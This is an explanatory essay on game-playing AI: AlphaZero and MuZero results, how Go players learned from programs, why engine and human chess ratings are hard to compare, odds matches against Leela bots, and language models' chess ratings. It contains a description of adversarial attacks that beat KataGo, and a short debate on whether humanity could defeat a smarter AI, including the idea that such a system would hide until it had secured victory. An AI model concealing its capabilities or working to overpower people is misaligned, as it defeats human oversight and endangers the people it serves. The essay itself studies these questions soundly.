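*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, presented the full results in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero played against the chess engine Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo and the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
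| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Final match | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The 2017 preprint had reported only 21 million games and 34 hours of training for Go, a discrepancy that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita (2019) pointed out in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*. The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. A single chip would have taken about five years to generate the chess games.

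The preprint had also reported a first match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a comment published in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical moves. The version of Stockfish was a year old, ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero ran on a supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop.

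The 1,000-game match answered most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish's memory for analysed positions rose from 1 to 32 gigabytes. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish also had endgame tables. In further matches, AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but fell behind with a thirtieth. As for hardware, ChessBase compared the chips AlphaZero used during play with a $1,200 graphics card.

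As Romstad had expected, there were more draws under normal conditions, with their share rising from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match and 57 per cent in the second. By the Elo formula, its lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. AlphaZero was still ahead under normal conditions, but the unusual conditions of the first match had probably exaggerated its advantage.

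Google DeepMind ran all these matches itself, but its results have independent support. Volunteers built an engine, Leela Chess Zero, from the published description, and it soon competed with the best chess engines in public tournaments.

### A general method and separate players

AlphaZero is the name of both a method and the players it produced. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, and changed only two settings, which controlled how much the program experimented and how fast it learned. Earlier programs that could play many games were comparatively weak. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

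The same learning method worked for several games, but each trained network could play only one. The chess network could not play Go because it took in positions on an 8-by-8 board and chose from a list of 4,672 moves that did not include placing a stone. The Go network's training also started from random numbers, so it did not benefit from the 44 million games of chess. By contrast, a human chess player who takes up Go can still play chess and already knows to consider the opponent's reply.

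Someone could put the three networks into one program that recognises the board and switches to the right network. This program would beat everyone at all three games, but it could not play a fourth. General capability includes competence at unfamiliar tasks, so even a long list of mastered games is poor evidence of it.

A better test is how much work people must do to apply a method to a new game. AlphaZero's method does better on this test than Deep Blue's hand-built one. People had to program the rules and decide how to represent positions and moves, but the system learned how to play through training. The new game still had to be similar, however. In their 2018 article, Silver and colleagues acknowledge that systems which master a skill often fail at "even slightly modified tasks", and call AlphaZero a step towards overcoming this.

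The learning method and the players it produces would also get different Legg–Hutter scores. A trained chess network would score about as badly as Deep Blue, but the complete learning program might do better if its training counted as part of the test. AlphaZero's victories are therefore better evidence of what its developers could build next than of what any one of its networks could do.

### Which requirements MuZero relaxed

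AlphaZero's method relied on conditions that many board games meet. The rules are fixed, and AlphaZero used an exact simulator to determine which moves were legal, what position each led to and whether the game was over. Every game has a clear result, and a program can play practice games far faster than a person, who would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million games at ten a day.

A company deciding where to build a factory has none of these advantages. It can't simulate its market exactly, its managers may still disagree years later about whether the choice was right, and it can't practise the decision millions of times.

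Google DeepMind's next program, MuZero, tested how well the method worked without these conditions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a network that learned to predict the consequences of moves. The network had to predict only what was useful for planning, namely good next moves, the likely result and any points scored along the way. It didn't have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go.

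MuZero still needed the real rules outside its search. The software that ran the games supplied the legal moves in the current position and the winner at the end. A person learning chess on a computer that rejects illegal moves and announces checkmate gets similar help, which is much less than a complete simulator would provide.

The team also trained MuZero on 57 single-player Atari video games, where it learned from points instead of wins and losses. Its median score was 2,041 on a scale where human testers score 100. The program can therefore learn without a winner, but it still needs a numerical measure of how well it is doing.

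MuZero reduced the need for practice without removing it. The main version trained on 20 billion video frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. Another version used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731. A person could play that much, though the testers surely had far less practice.

Each game still needed its own training. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. They also did not yet teach the network to predict chance events, such as the roll of a die, leaving that for later work.

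### What people learned from the programs

Professional Go players began to play better after AlphaGo's victory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They used KataGo, a later Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after KataGo's own choice. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points by which it falls short of KataGo's choice, so a move that gives a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's gives 55 scores 97.

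The quality of professional Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's win and the release of strong programs in 2017. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points on average. Novel moves, those that made a game differ from every earlier game in the records, improved by about 1.1 points. They had been about 0.6 points worse than familiar moves before 2016, but only 0.1 points worse afterwards. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

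The players could simply have memorised the programs' moves, but three results suggest that they did more than this:

- The roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved.
- So did moves after the 20th, when nearly every game has reached a position that neither player has seen before.
- So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of professional Go, suggests that seeing a program's reasoning helped players improve.

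This evidence lacks a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, although the sudden change after decades of little progress makes other explanations less likely. KataGo also evaluated the moves, so players who adopted its style may have scored higher because their moves resembled its own. It evaluates moves very well but not infallibly, since people have found ways to beat it.

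Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested learning more directly in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they looked for concepts that AlphaZero used but that were missing from human games. They searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that accompanied particular plans, and kept only those they could teach to another program. For each concept, they chose positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it.

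Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to find the best moves in the positions unaided. Next they studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally they tried new positions that involved the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Some of AlphaZero's plans went against what chess players learn. In one, it advanced a pawn that was sheltering its own king, to gain space and open lines. A grandmaster called the idea "not natural". The grandmasters did not learn every concept they were shown. One found AlphaZero's move before seeing any of its analysis, then missed the move in a later position that used the same concept.

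The percentages come from only 12 or 16 positions per player at each stage. Together, the four players found 13 of 52 moves before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The later positions may have been easier, and no other grandmasters tried both sets without seeing the analysis. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Still, the rise from 25 to 46 per cent after such brief study suggests that the players could learn at least some of these ideas, even though they had not found them on their own.

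We can learn more about combined human intelligence from the Go results. Professionals had studied each other's games for decades, in a field with many experts and clear results, and still overlooked ideas that they could use within a few years of seeing them. Experts can therefore sometimes understand ideas that their whole field has failed to find.

Such learning also changes the human side of a comparison. If professionals improve by studying a program, its lead over them shrinks although the program hasn't changed. Human Elo ratings could stay the same if every player improved equally, which is why Shin and colleagues needed a program to judge the moves. A claim that a program plays better than all humans combined therefore needs a date. Even if computers were banned from the match, today's players would still remember what they had learned from them, so they would not be equivalent to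 the players of 2015. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by limiting the experts to the textbooks and technology of 2010.

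## How far chess and Go programs are ahead of people, and where they fail

The best chess programs would certainly beat Magnus Carlsen in a match, but the size of their lead is much less certain, because their ratings and his come from separate sets of games. Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, and engine testers give the best programs 3600 or more. Many people simply subtract one number from the other. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an essay on the limits of chess engines, puts Stockfish at 3700, more than 800 points above Carlsen's record. If the two ratings were comparable, the Elo formula would give Carlsen about one point in 100 games.

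### Why the ratings can't be subtracted

A rating describes a player relative to others in the same pool, the group who play each other in rated games. Carlsen earned his rating against people in games that last several hours, while Stockfish earns its ratings against other engines, often in games of a few minutes. Since Elo ratings have no natural zero, only games between people and engines could show how the two sets of ratings compare, and people rarely play serious games against a full-strength engine.

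*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) contains two lists from the volunteers behind the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) that both include the engines Stockfish 18 and Dragon. One list covers Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and the other uses a set of 324 starting positions.

| | Fischer Random list | List with 324 starting positions |
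|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 3829 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3998 | 3734 |
| Stockfish's lead over Dragon | 95 | 95 |
| Stockfish's rating minus Carlsen's 2882 | 1211 | 947 |

Stockfish's rating lead over Dragon is exactly the same across the lists. Its lead over Carlsen differs by 264 points between them, because the general level of each list's ratings is a convention.

Engine ratings also vary with the pace of play. De Billoëz (2026) reported in *Real engine ELO* that Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of almost 3800 in fast games and 3600 in slower ones. Carlsen would expect to score about 0.5 points in 100 games against Stockfish based on the first rating, and 1.6 based on the second. De Billoëz thought at least one rating must be wrong. John Kominek, who tests engines, replied in the same discussion that each can be right within its own rating pool.

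Testers sometimes lower all the ratings on a list, even though the programs play as well as before. Those who ran the Swedish SSDF list took off about 280 points in total between 1985 and 2000 to keep its ratings in line with those of human players. The CCRL has also taken 100 points off its lists (Banks, *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*). Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), another testing site, calls its unit "Celo", for computer Elo, on the grounds that engines no longer have realistic human ratings.

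Raising or lowering every rating on one list by the same amount may not be enough to align it with another. Computer Chess Index (2026) runs bots that play people and other programs on the chess site Lichess, and compares their Lichess ratings with their ratings against engines. In its rough conversion, a gap of 182 points on the engine scale corresponds to only 100 on Lichess. If that is right, the two scales differ in the size of a point as well as in their starting point.

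Kominek found that separate rating pools can reverse the order of two programs. He gave several versions of Stockfish more and more computing per move. Above a certain amount, each version played only against copies of itself with more or less computing. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600, although Kominek has no doubt that the newer versions would easily beat the older ones. Version 10 also rated higher than version 11, but when the two played each other with equal computing, version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50.

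Draws explain part of this, because the newer versions could draw some games whatever their opponent did. If a player can draw half its games against anybody, even a perfect opponent can score at most 75 per cent, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 191 points.

### Games with a missing piece

Handicap games avoid the problem of separate pools because people play the engine directly. In normal games a grandmaster would lose nearly every time, so the results can't show whether the engine is somewhat stronger or vastly stronger. Starting the engine without a knight, which chess players call giving odds, brings the scores closer to even, so they measure the gap better.

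Volunteers built the best-known odds-playing bots by adapting Leela Chess Zero, the engine that follows AlphaZero's published method. They trained special networks for games that start with a piece missing. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers, and people can play them on Lichess. The table gives the human side's score in some of these games.

| Engine's handicap | Time per player | Human side | Human score |
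|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 2 out of 16 (12.5%) |
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | Aleksandr Lenderman | 3 out of 18 (17%) |
| Knight | 20 minutes + 5 seconds | An unnamed Israeli grandmaster | 4.5 out of 10 (45%) |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | 4.5 out of 14 (32%) |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 14.5 out of 59 (25%) |
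| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | 9 out of 31 (29%) |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong | 20 out of 34 (59%) |

Lenderman's match was an early success for the project, with Leela taking 83 per cent of the points. According to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), the best earlier result at knight odds and a similar pace was by Komodo Dragon, which took a third of the points in three matches against grandmasters.

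The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Nakamura was second in the world rankings when he played the knight-odds bot in the spring of 2025. He planned to play three games, but after winning the first and losing the next two, he kept going in the hope of a second win and at one point lost ten in a row. He still did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4 per cent in 80 games without a win, according to Kaufman in Guier's forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025).

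Several weeks later Nakamura tried the larger handicap of a rook, expecting it to make more of a difference. He lost seven games, drew five and won two, even though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that the bot had somewhat faster hardware by then. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds, with only a minute or so per player for each game.

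These bots are specialists, so their results don't apply to every strong engine. One forum member described them as playing the trickiest move instead of the strongest. Kaufman disagreed, at least about their habit of avoiding exchanges. He argued that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. But he added that the bots' advantage over normal engines is probably smaller against a traditional engine, which suggests that they partly exploit the kinds of mistakes people make.

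### More time helps the person

The chess site's short time limit accounts for a large part of Nakamura's defeat. His score of 12.5 per cent corresponds to a deficit of 338 Elo points. Kaufman first guessed that a knight-odds match would be about even with ten minutes per player plus five seconds a move. Another forum member objected that Nakamura could hardly gain 338 points from three times as much thinking time. Kaufman then estimated the gain at about 200 points, but still expected a close match because Nakamura had resigned some games early to save time. The unnamed Israeli grandmaster, whose result appears in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, came within one point of an even score with 20 minutes on the clock.

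An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gave people far more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players sat at real boards with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot played at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew eight and lost five.

A performance rating is the rating that would make such a result exactly what the Elo formula predicts. The human side's average rating was 2166. The bot scored 22 points to 9, which corresponds to a lead of

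400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155,

so its performance rating was 2166 + 155 = 2321. In blitz games against grandmasters from the top 50, who averaged 2714, the same calculation gives 2909. The bot was therefore almost 600 points more effective when both sides had to hurry. Put another way, masters and club players with an hour and a half did slightly better than the world's elite with three minutes.

Unlike the engine lists, these two figures are on the human scale, because all the opponents were people, but they are still rough. Most of the players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23, when ratings often lag behind ability, so 2321 may be too low. The bot also accepts early draws by repetition when it is behind, and weaker players were happy to take them. Winning was very hard even with an extra rook. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves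 with Stockfish's, and some people lost with 90 to 92.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who scored more than half over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds, in which the engine plays without its queen and the person without a knight. The engine won over 86 per cent of the points in the first 300 games against International Masters and a grandmaster, who had three minutes per game and usually no extra time per move. Kaufman then added one second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), two grandmasters and nine International Masters still fell far short of an even score, except for Felix Xie, an International Master who lost 32–25. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, finishing ahead 20–14 after a losing record on his first day.

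One second a move helps because the person usually has to play a long game. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, which aimed for blocked positions where their extra material was hard to use. Practicing against the queen-odds bots beforehand also helped Xiong. Professional Go players have likewise found that people can learn from a program that outplays them.

Another way to handicap a program is to give it less time. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds for the whole game if the champion had two hours. This was an estimate, not the result of a match.

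### How much material makes up for skill

A knight's value in Elo points depends on who is playing, so we can't find the full engine's strength by adding a fixed number to the bot's performance rating. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight makes up for a rating gap of about 1000 points when the weaker player is an International Master, about 600 when Kaufman plays an 1800-rated student, and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident so often that one more or less hardly matters.

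Kaufman puts the break-even point for knight odds in slow games at about 2600. Adding his figure of 1000 for the missing knight gives about 3600 for the engine with all its pieces, which is close to Stockfish's rating in slower engine games. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 1000 may come partly from engine ratings.

titotal, a blogger with an estimated rating of only 1100, tested how much material would be enough to beat Stockfish 14. With an extra queen, titotal won about 90 per cent of the games, losing only one in ten. Two extra bishops gave two wins and two losses. An extra rook gave some 20 losses in a row, then a draw, and only after about 30 more games a win.

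Beginners learn that a rook is worth five points and two bishops six, so one extra point apparently raised the success rate from about 2 per cent to about 50. titotal explains that a rook spends the opening in the corner of the board, where it does little, and Stockfish can use that time to win material back. Bishops come into play much sooner. titotal also advised exchanging pieces whenever possible. A side with 39 points against 30 has 30 per cent more material, but after each side loses its bishops and knights, it has 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more.

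titotal used these results to question a common argument about AI, that people can't hope to beat a more intelligent opponent. A sufficiently large advantage in resources can make up for a gap in skill, and humanity might begin a conflict with far more resources than an AI system that it had discovered early. Some readers objected that a clever system would not reveal itself until it had already secured its victory.

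The Leela bots raise a different problem for the argument. Kaufman says that a person needs almost the strength of an International Master to break even against the queen-odds bot in blitz, whereas titotal, who is about 1300 rating points weaker, won easily against Stockfish. titotal probably had more time, but Stockfish also chose its moves as though its opponent would reply perfectly. When every move loses against perfect play, a program needs another way to find the move that gives a fallible person the most trouble, and the Leela bots learned to do this. titotal is right that some advantage is always too large for skill to overcome, but an experiment with one strong program can make the advantage needed look much smaller than it is.

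### Teams of people and engines

For several years, a person working with an engine played better than either could alone. Kasparov writes in The New York Review of Books that in 1998 he and Veselin Topalov drew a match 3–3 in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the machines removed his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 an online chess tournament let anyone enter with any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines did better than even the strongest machines alone. Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs won, using three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that good methods for working with the machines had mattered more than the strength of the players or the computers.

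By 2014 the engines were much stronger. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky describes playing Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, a six-year-old engine rated about 240 points lower. He lost three games and drew one, scoring 0.5 points. By the Elo formula, Rybka alone should have scored about 0.8. The result gives no sign that Naroditsky improved on Rybka's play, though four games are far too few to conclude that he made it worse.

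His account of the games shows that his own judgement clearly helped only in the fourth. In the first, he followed Rybka's suggestion of a pawn move that lost a pawn for nothing, and later ignored a correct suggestion because he had stopped trusting the program. In the second, he had a defensible position after more than 50 moves, but he was tired and quickly played a losing move that Rybka briefly ranked first. In the fourth, he went against Rybka's recommendations and chose an opening that he knew well and that leads to blocked positions. Stockfish allowed him to close the board, and neither side could make progress.

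A reader commenting on the article asked a better question, which was whether a grandmaster and Stockfish together could beat Stockfish alone. The Google DeepMind researchers considered a similar test of "human obsolescence", meaning that people add nothing to what the machine can do by itself.

Correspondence chess, whose international federation allows engines, is the nearest thing to a continuing trial of whether people add anything to engine play. The Chessgames crowds' unbeaten record suggests that people still contributed in the years after 2006. Their opponents had engines too, so the crowds' advantage must have come from something other than access to engines. That could have been better judgement, but it could also have been more computers.

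Since then, draws have become so common that almost every game in recent correspondence world championship finals has ended in one. People may no longer improve on the engines' moves, or their improvements may be unable to change the result because the opponent's moves are already good enough to draw. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, even a player with perfect advice couldn't beat an opponent who made no mistakes.

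A reader of Naroditsky's article quotes a more optimistic view from the grandmaster Ljubomir Ljubojević. Ljubojević said he sometimes chose a move by intuition that his engine didn't rank in its top five, and after 40 hours of calculation the engine's analysis supported his move. His account would be more persuasive if he had also counted how often his intuition was wrong. A proper trial would enter engines playing alone in a correspondence tournament against people using the same engines and hardware. If the people did no better over several hundred games, that would be good reason to think they add nothing.

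### Positions that a beginner judges better

Naroditsky's draw depended on engines' known weakness in judging fortresses, which are positions where one side has less material but the other cannot break through. In the example from *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, White has extra pieces that can do nothing useful, and Black can move the king back and forth forever. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluated it as winning for White.

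Engines misjudge fortresses because they search only a limited number of moves ahead. A game is drawn if both sides make 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and this rule often ends games with a fortress. When the fortress begins, the draw is 100 ply away, which is deeper than a normal search goes. Until the draw comes within range, the program keeps finding positions in which White has more material and nothing bad has happened. A person can recognize the draw without counting moves, because whatever stops White from getting through on the next move will also stop it on every later one. In Naroditsky's fourth game, Stockfish rated its position as better and moved its pieces back and forth for almost 50 moves before the rule ended the game.

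A commenter on the essay explains why developers were slow to fix this. They accept a change to Stockfish only after it passes a series of games between versions of the program. Fortresses are rare in those games, and the small gain from recognising them had not been worth the added complexity. The weakness therefore survived a test of average results, though a test of individual positions would have exposed it at once.

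Stockfish's developers say in the notes for version 18 that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions. The essay's author expected that such a fix was possible but thought the problem went deeper. Some chess puzzles have solutions a couple of hundred moves long. People can solve them by seeing that each move is forced, while an engine has too many side lines to search. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in games between them. It may have narrowed the gap further, but the higher rating is weak evidence of that, because a program can gain 44 points without solving any more of these puzzles.

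### How weak opponents beat KataGo

Stockfish usually loses at most half a point when it misjudges a fortress. KataGo, the superhuman Go program that researchers used to grade professionals' moves, had a weakness that could lose it whole games. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, so it had rarely faced opponents who play in ways it never would.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first version won on a technicality by ending games early, under scoring rules that gave KataGo no credit for areas it had not yet fully secured. Many Go players did not regard this as a real defeat.

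The second attacker won by capturing stones, and no one could dispute the scoring. It beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, with KataGo searching enough positions to play at a superhuman level. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker builds a small, safe group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
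3. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

A competent amateur would notice the danger many moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur, learned the method by studying the attacker's games, and in early 2023 he beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played.

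The attackers did not play Go well in general. Amateurs could easily beat the first one, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circle of wins, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Ratings work only where players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weak ones.

Go programmers tried to remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

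| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions that show the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo and the attacker against each other in turn | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another (a vision transformer) | 78% |

The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but none stopped an attacker that could be trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one and again captured a ring of stones. The program had learned to recognise particular rings but not the general rule that a ring can be captured.

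The contest was arguably unfair, because the attacker could practise against a fixed opponent that never learned from its defeats. A human champion who lost to this trick would probably be ready for it by the next day. The results establish that KataGo had a serious flaw, but we don't know what weaknesses a similar search would find in human experts, because no one can play a fixed copy of a champion a million times.

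### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Calling a program superhuman can mean that it scores better on average than any person, which is easily true of Stockfish and KataGo. It can also mean that the program is better than people in every position, which is not true of the versions of Stockfish that misjudged the fortresses. Or it can mean that no opponent can beat the program, even one who has studied its weaknesses, and KataGo falls far short of that standard.

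Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A program that follows the proof for checkers can't lose from the normal starting position, but the proof covers only a small share of the game's positions, so the program might play badly from other positions. It might also win fewer games against people than a program that takes risks.

Which of these failures count in a comparison with humanity as a whole depends on what combined human intelligence means. If it includes everything that at least one person can do, a single beginner who recognises a fortress is enough to show that the engine doesn't exceed it. If it means what people can achieve together, Pelrine's victories over KataGo count as well, although people needed a computer to discover the method, which Go players hadn't found in years of studying KataGo's games. By 2023 an amateur was beating KataGo almost every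 time, though two years earlier it would have seemed safe to claim that the program was stronger than all human players combined.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that an AI system could defeat humanity without being better at everything, just as Stockfish beats everyone despite its blind spots. Its example is a system that beats people at every task except the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

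This is right for chess. If a fortress arises in one game out of 100 and the engine loses half a point each time, it loses only half a point per 100 games, which no opponent would notice. But this calculation assumes that opponents can't make the bad positions more frequent, and KataGo's opponents could. The kind of ring that led KataGo to lose was rare in normal games, but an opponent who aimed for it won nearly every game. Being better on average is therefore enough to dominate when opponents can't find a program's weak points or can't bring about the positions that expose them.

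Whether people could exploit a blind spot in a conflict with an AI system would depend largely on how much practice they had. KataGo's attackers could lose as many games as they liked while they searched for a method, and their opponent stayed the same. People who faced a hostile system might get only one attempt, against an opponent that was also learning, so the essay is right that they shouldn't count on its blind spots to save them. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud is in KataGo's position. Criminals can try many methods, so the bank needs a system that holds up against even the most effective one.

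## Language models at chess, in mathematics and on a single scale

Stockfish and KataGo each play one game. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained first to predict text and then usually to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. The same model can therefore play chess, write software and prove theorems. Language models come much closer to general capability than any game engine, but they are far better at some things than at others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It plays chess about as well as a decent club player.

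### Games against random moves

In 2025 most language models could not reliably beat a program that picks its moves at random. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against such a program. On each turn, the model could request the board position, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had no access to the earlier moves of the game. A model lost if it went through ten exchanges without moving or gave three invalid replies in one exchange. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

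| Average result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkmates the random player | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Random player checkmates the model | 0% | 2.8% |
| Model loses by failing to follow the instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other models lost mostly through invalid replies, such as illegal moves, and rarely through bad play. Even when they avoided invalid replies, they seldom beat an opponent that chose its moves at random. Qwen2.5-Max, one of the best of these models, drew 29 of its 30 games.

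OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games when the setting for how long it reasons was medium. Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength whose levels correspond to Chess.com ratings. At its low setting, o3 rated about 758 on that scale, slightly above the site's average player.

### Why the ratings disagree

Another test had given o3 a rating more than 900 points higher. In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, where language models play each other at chess. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, Grok 4, a rating of 1395, after more than 40 games between each pair of models. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the list by February 2026.

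Two other lists cover newer models. *ChessBench* (2026) gives figures from July 2026, and *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes models released up to November. The Lichess list often gives one model several ratings because it treats each reasoning setting as a separate player.

| Model | LLM Chess | Game Arena | ChessBench | Lichess-based list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 758 | 1686 | Not in top five | 1334 |
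| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 1149 | 2037 to 2178 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | – | – | 1119 | 378 to 523 |

Part of the disagreement comes from separate rating pools, as it does for engines. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, a Chess.com rating can't be compared with one from the international chess federation. But the lists differ in more than their zero points, because the gaps between models also vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 30 points on ChessBench and by more than 1,500 on the Lichess-based list.

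The rules of the tests matter more. LLM Chess lets a model request the legal moves but never shows it how the position arose. Game Arena provides no list of legal moves, and persistent illegal moves can forfeit the game, according to Jacobs in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*. For the Lichess-based list, a model is given the board and all the moves so far, and its second illegal move forfeits the game.

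A small difference in the rate of illegal moves can decide many games under such a rule. On the Lichess-based list, 97.2 per cent of GPT-5.5's moves at its high setting were legal at the first attempt, and 99.5 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. Suppose that a game lasts 40 moves and that mistakes are independent. The chance of two or more illegal moves is then

1 − 0.972⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.028 × 0.972³⁹ ≈ 0.31

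for GPT-5.5, but only 0.02 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 would forfeit almost a third of its games, however well it played in the others.

ChessBench measures this problem with a coherence score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915, so at most 8.5 per cent of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating but a coherence score of only 0.810, so up to 19 per cent of its games may have contained one. People who know the rules very rarely make such mistakes.

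These figures come from a summary that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). The summary attributes the illegal moves to a failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent. This evidence is ambiguous, because the model still made illegal moves 27 per cent of the time with the list, so it had some other difficulty as well, perhaps with the required format. On the Lichess-based list, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 made legal moves 95 per cent of the time without such help.

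The summary also calls the weakness architectural, which is doubtful because a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to play chess very well. One with 270 million adjustable numbers, small by current standards, reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess without searching ahead. Its training data came from 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated. Language models get far less training of this kind.

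### The newest models

The Lichess-based list has the most recent ratings, although many of them are calculated from only a few games. It does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

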